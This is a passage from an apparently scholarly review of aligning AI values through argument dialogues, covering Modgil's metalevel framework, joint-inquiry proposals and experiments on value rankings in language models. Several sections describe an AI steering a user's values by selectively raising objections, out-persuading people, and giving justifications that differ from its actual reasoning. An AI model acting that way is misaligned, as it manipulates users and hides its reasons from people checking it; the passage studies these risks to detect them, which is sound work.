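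People could give an AI system reasons to revise the value system it has learned for them, if it treated that value system as a claim supported by evidence. For example, the AI might claim that Katie's choices show she ranks comfort above speed, and Katie could reply that she took the train because it was cheaper. In a metalevel framework, her reply would attack the argument that represents her as an audience that puts comfort first. The AI would thus learn a first guess at her values and correct it through conversation. This fits the definition in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a review of 172 papers to define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents.

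### Whether people can settle ethical questions

Modgil illustrates how people handle hard ethical questions with the British government's inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The inquiry led to a law in 1990. The example shows that people who are unsure about a new technology can still reach a decision by discussing it, but no AI system was involved.

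Modgil includes an AI system because it would have far better access to information and could look further into the future, while people would contribute their values. The system would help most when a dispute depends on consequences, and less in a dispute like Trevor and Katie's, where both agree about the journey times and the seats. Even in a dispute like theirs, a fact can sometimes support a ranking, as it did for the judge in Hal's case.

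The proposed solution also depends on people's competence. A formal model can work out which arguments survive, but someone still has to decide whether their premises are true and whether the reasons for a ranking are good. People who cannot reliably answer an ethical question may not be able to judge arguments about it either.

Judging a reason is often easier than thinking of one. Modgil draws on a theory by the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier that human reasoning evolved to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. People reasoning alone tend to look for support for what they already believe. In a group, others look for the counterarguments, and the results are better. However, Modgil notes that this assumes the participants share an interest in finding the truth or the right decision.

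### Inquiry instead of persuasion

An AI system may not share that interest, and it may be much better at arguing. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cite research in which frontier systems were more persuasive than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win. A person could therefore adopt the system's ordering of values during a dialogue and believe she had worked it out herself. If the system then learned her values from what she said, it would be learning values it had given her.

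Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues respond that the dialogue should be a joint inquiry. Unlike in persuasion, the parties to an inquiry can build one argument together, and either can attack their own arguments. The system should explore the possible ethical positions with the user without trying to persuade her of any of them.

This is the right aim, but rules of dialogue cannot guarantee it, because a rule that allows a system to attack its own argument does not make it do so. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect inquiry to reach the correct result if the participants are honest and make every move that the rules allow. They consider these assumptions reasonable because the participants are cooperating, but it is uncertain whether the system is cooperating.

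They also want the system to choose its questions strategically, since no real conversation can include every permitted move. The system could then influence the user's ranking while saying only true things, by raising the objections to one side and leaving out those to the other. A formal record of the dialogue would make this easier to detect, because a second person or system could check it for permitted objections that nobody raised.

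### A dispute about two rights

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues illustrate joint inquiry with a conversation between a user and an imaginary language model. The user proposes making abortion illegal and, when the model asks why, says that abortion ends a life early and that all humans have a right to life. Her remarks together form a complete argument, a. The model then asks about a woman's right to choose. When the user does not follow, it spells out a second argument, b, that making abortion illegal would violate that right. Arguments a and b attack each other.

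The user replies that the right to life takes precedence. Under this ranking, b no longer defeats a, so her original claim is established. The AI system then asks why, and the claim is no longer established. To re-establish it, she has to give a metalevel argument for ranking a above b.

Without the ranking, the claim is no longer sceptically justified, but it is still credulously justified, so the model has not refuted it. The same question would have the same effect on someone who ranked the right to choose first. Asking it is fair as long as the model would ask it of either side.

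If the user finds no reason that settles the matter, the model might turn to consequences and offer studies showing that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries. Someone who thinks that benefits cannot justify violating a right can accept these studies and keep her ranking. The studies bear on her ranking only when combined with a further argument about how much consequences count against rights. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues therefore want metalevel argument schemes that combine the conclusions of different ethical theories.

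In their example, someone asks for both the positive and the negative consequences of legalising or prohibiting abortion, but the sample answer contains evidence for only one side. This is harmless in a short illustration, but in a real conversation such selective evidence would make it hard for the person to notice being steered.

Another of their examples works better as inquiry. After the user appeals to the right to life, the model asks what she thinks of the death penalty. She supports it, and the model points out the contradiction. She then refines her principle so that all humans have a right to life except those who have taken another person's life. This resembles Carla's more specific version of respect for property. The new principle still supports her view of abortion, so the model has improved her position without moving her towards the opposite one.

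### What such a dialogue needs

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list six requirements and report how far researchers had got with each by 2024.

| Requirement | State in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A strategy for choosing the next argument scheme or critical question | Open |
| Ways to turn incomplete remarks into complete arguments | Solved for standard ASPIC+, but not for dialogues about preferences |
| Argument schemes and critical questions for ethics | In progress, based on debates from the website Kialo |
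| Schemes and critical questions for metalevel arguments | Proposed as part of the same work |
| Proof that dialogues about preferences and values establish exactly the claims that the arguments justify | Missing |
| Moves such as exposing a contradiction, and the changes of belief that follow | Partly solved, since no model covers the changes of belief |

Modgil's conjecture that the moves and the arguments determine the same winner applies only to persuasion dialogues, and it was still unproved in 2024. The missing proof is the most serious gap for disputes about value orderings.

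Incomplete remarks can also be ambiguous. In Modgil's example, one speaker argues that newspapers should not report on a former politician's private life, because he is no longer a public figure and the information is not in the public interest. Another replies that he is a United Nations envoy, which could mean either that he is still a public figure or that the information is in the public interest after all. A good dialogue system would prompt the first speaker to ask which.

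In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also thought that language models were not ready for such dialogues. Models could identify which scheme an argument followed, but they confused similar schemes and had trouble identifying which critical question an argument responded to. Part of this assessment is now out of date, because in 2026 Henselmans and colleagues used a language model to identify the schemes in thousands of moral arguments and rewrite the critical questions to fit each case.

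### Rankings that language models express

Many experiments measure the value rankings that language models express. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas built around four pairs of conflicting values. The models preferred truth to loyalty, the community to the individual, and the long term to the short term. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used real dilemmas from Reddit and inferred the values of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash from the options each model chose. All three consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection.

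These experiments do not test whether a model can give a reason for its ranking or would change the ranking if given a good reason. They also infer values from choices, so correlated values could lead to wrong conclusions, as they did with the program in Shanghai. For instance, if the options that promote growth also tend to be more cautious, a preference for caution would look like a preference for growth.

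Other experiments supply a ranking and test whether models can use it. Yuan and colleagues found that explicit guidelines steered the models' choices better than examples did. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions and found that prompts containing a value system or an ethical theory made their judgements more consistent. In these experiments, the models reason with an ordering they have been given. A model that switches from truth to loyalty because of its prompt is following an instruction, and has been given no reason to think that loyalty matters more.

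### Language models that argue

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that tests of moral reasoning usually score only the final answer, and introduces a benchmark that requires models to write out their moral reasoning step by step. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tests whether models' evaluations of debates match those given by argumentation semantics. A partner in joint inquiry needs both skills, but a model could have them and still treat every value ordering as given.

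Henselmans and colleagues come closer to the dialogues Modgil has in mind. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for verdicts on 200 dilemmas without a clearly right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the argument scheme behind each verdict and put the scheme's critical questions to the model that had given the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the answers were acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Where possible, the researchers applied this procedure separately to the reasoning before a verdict and to the justification given with it.

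The share of defences that failed on at least one criterion ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures came from too little support for the conclusion, and the weak defences contained more hedging. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases, and more often qualified their position. The scoring does not distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones, and Henselmans and colleagues accept that conceding a point can be right when the other party has a stake in the answer.

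The most common scheme was value-based practical reasoning, which argues for an action by citing the value that its goal promotes. It accounted for about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. The models were therefore often weighing values, but the scores measure how well they defended a verdict, so a model can score well without defending the ranking of values behind that verdict.

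On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each of the eight models whose reasoning the judges could read used a different argument scheme in its justification than in its reasoning. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning. This is worrying for joint deliberation, because a user who argues with the justification may be answering reasons that played little part in the decision, while the value ordering that did play a part is never discussed.

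De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether rewarding good arguments makes a model's moral judgement better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote several arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the arguments it judged better. On other tests, the model changed as follows:

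| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options appear in reverse order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgments did not improve. This suggests a risk opposite to steering, because an AI system that accepts the user's framing will not question the ranking within that framing. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples made its verdicts even more stable, and only 2.1% changed when the order changed, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

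The training could not teach the model to reason explicitly about an ordering. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point out that their logical encoding treats both duties as absolute, so it cannot express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. The solver confirms that a conflict exists, and the model resolves it according to its own preference between arguments.

To test directly whether a model can reason about how it orders values, researchers could start with two values that it ranks the same way across many dilemmas. They would then give it either a relevant reason to reverse the ranking or an irrelevant one stated just as confidently. A model that responds to reasons should change its ranking only when the reason is relevant, and only for the dilemmas that the reason covers. If it changes its ranking in both cases, it is giving in to the user. Researchers could make the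 same comparison with people who have just discussed their values with an AI system, to find out whether the system's reasons or its confidence changed their minds.
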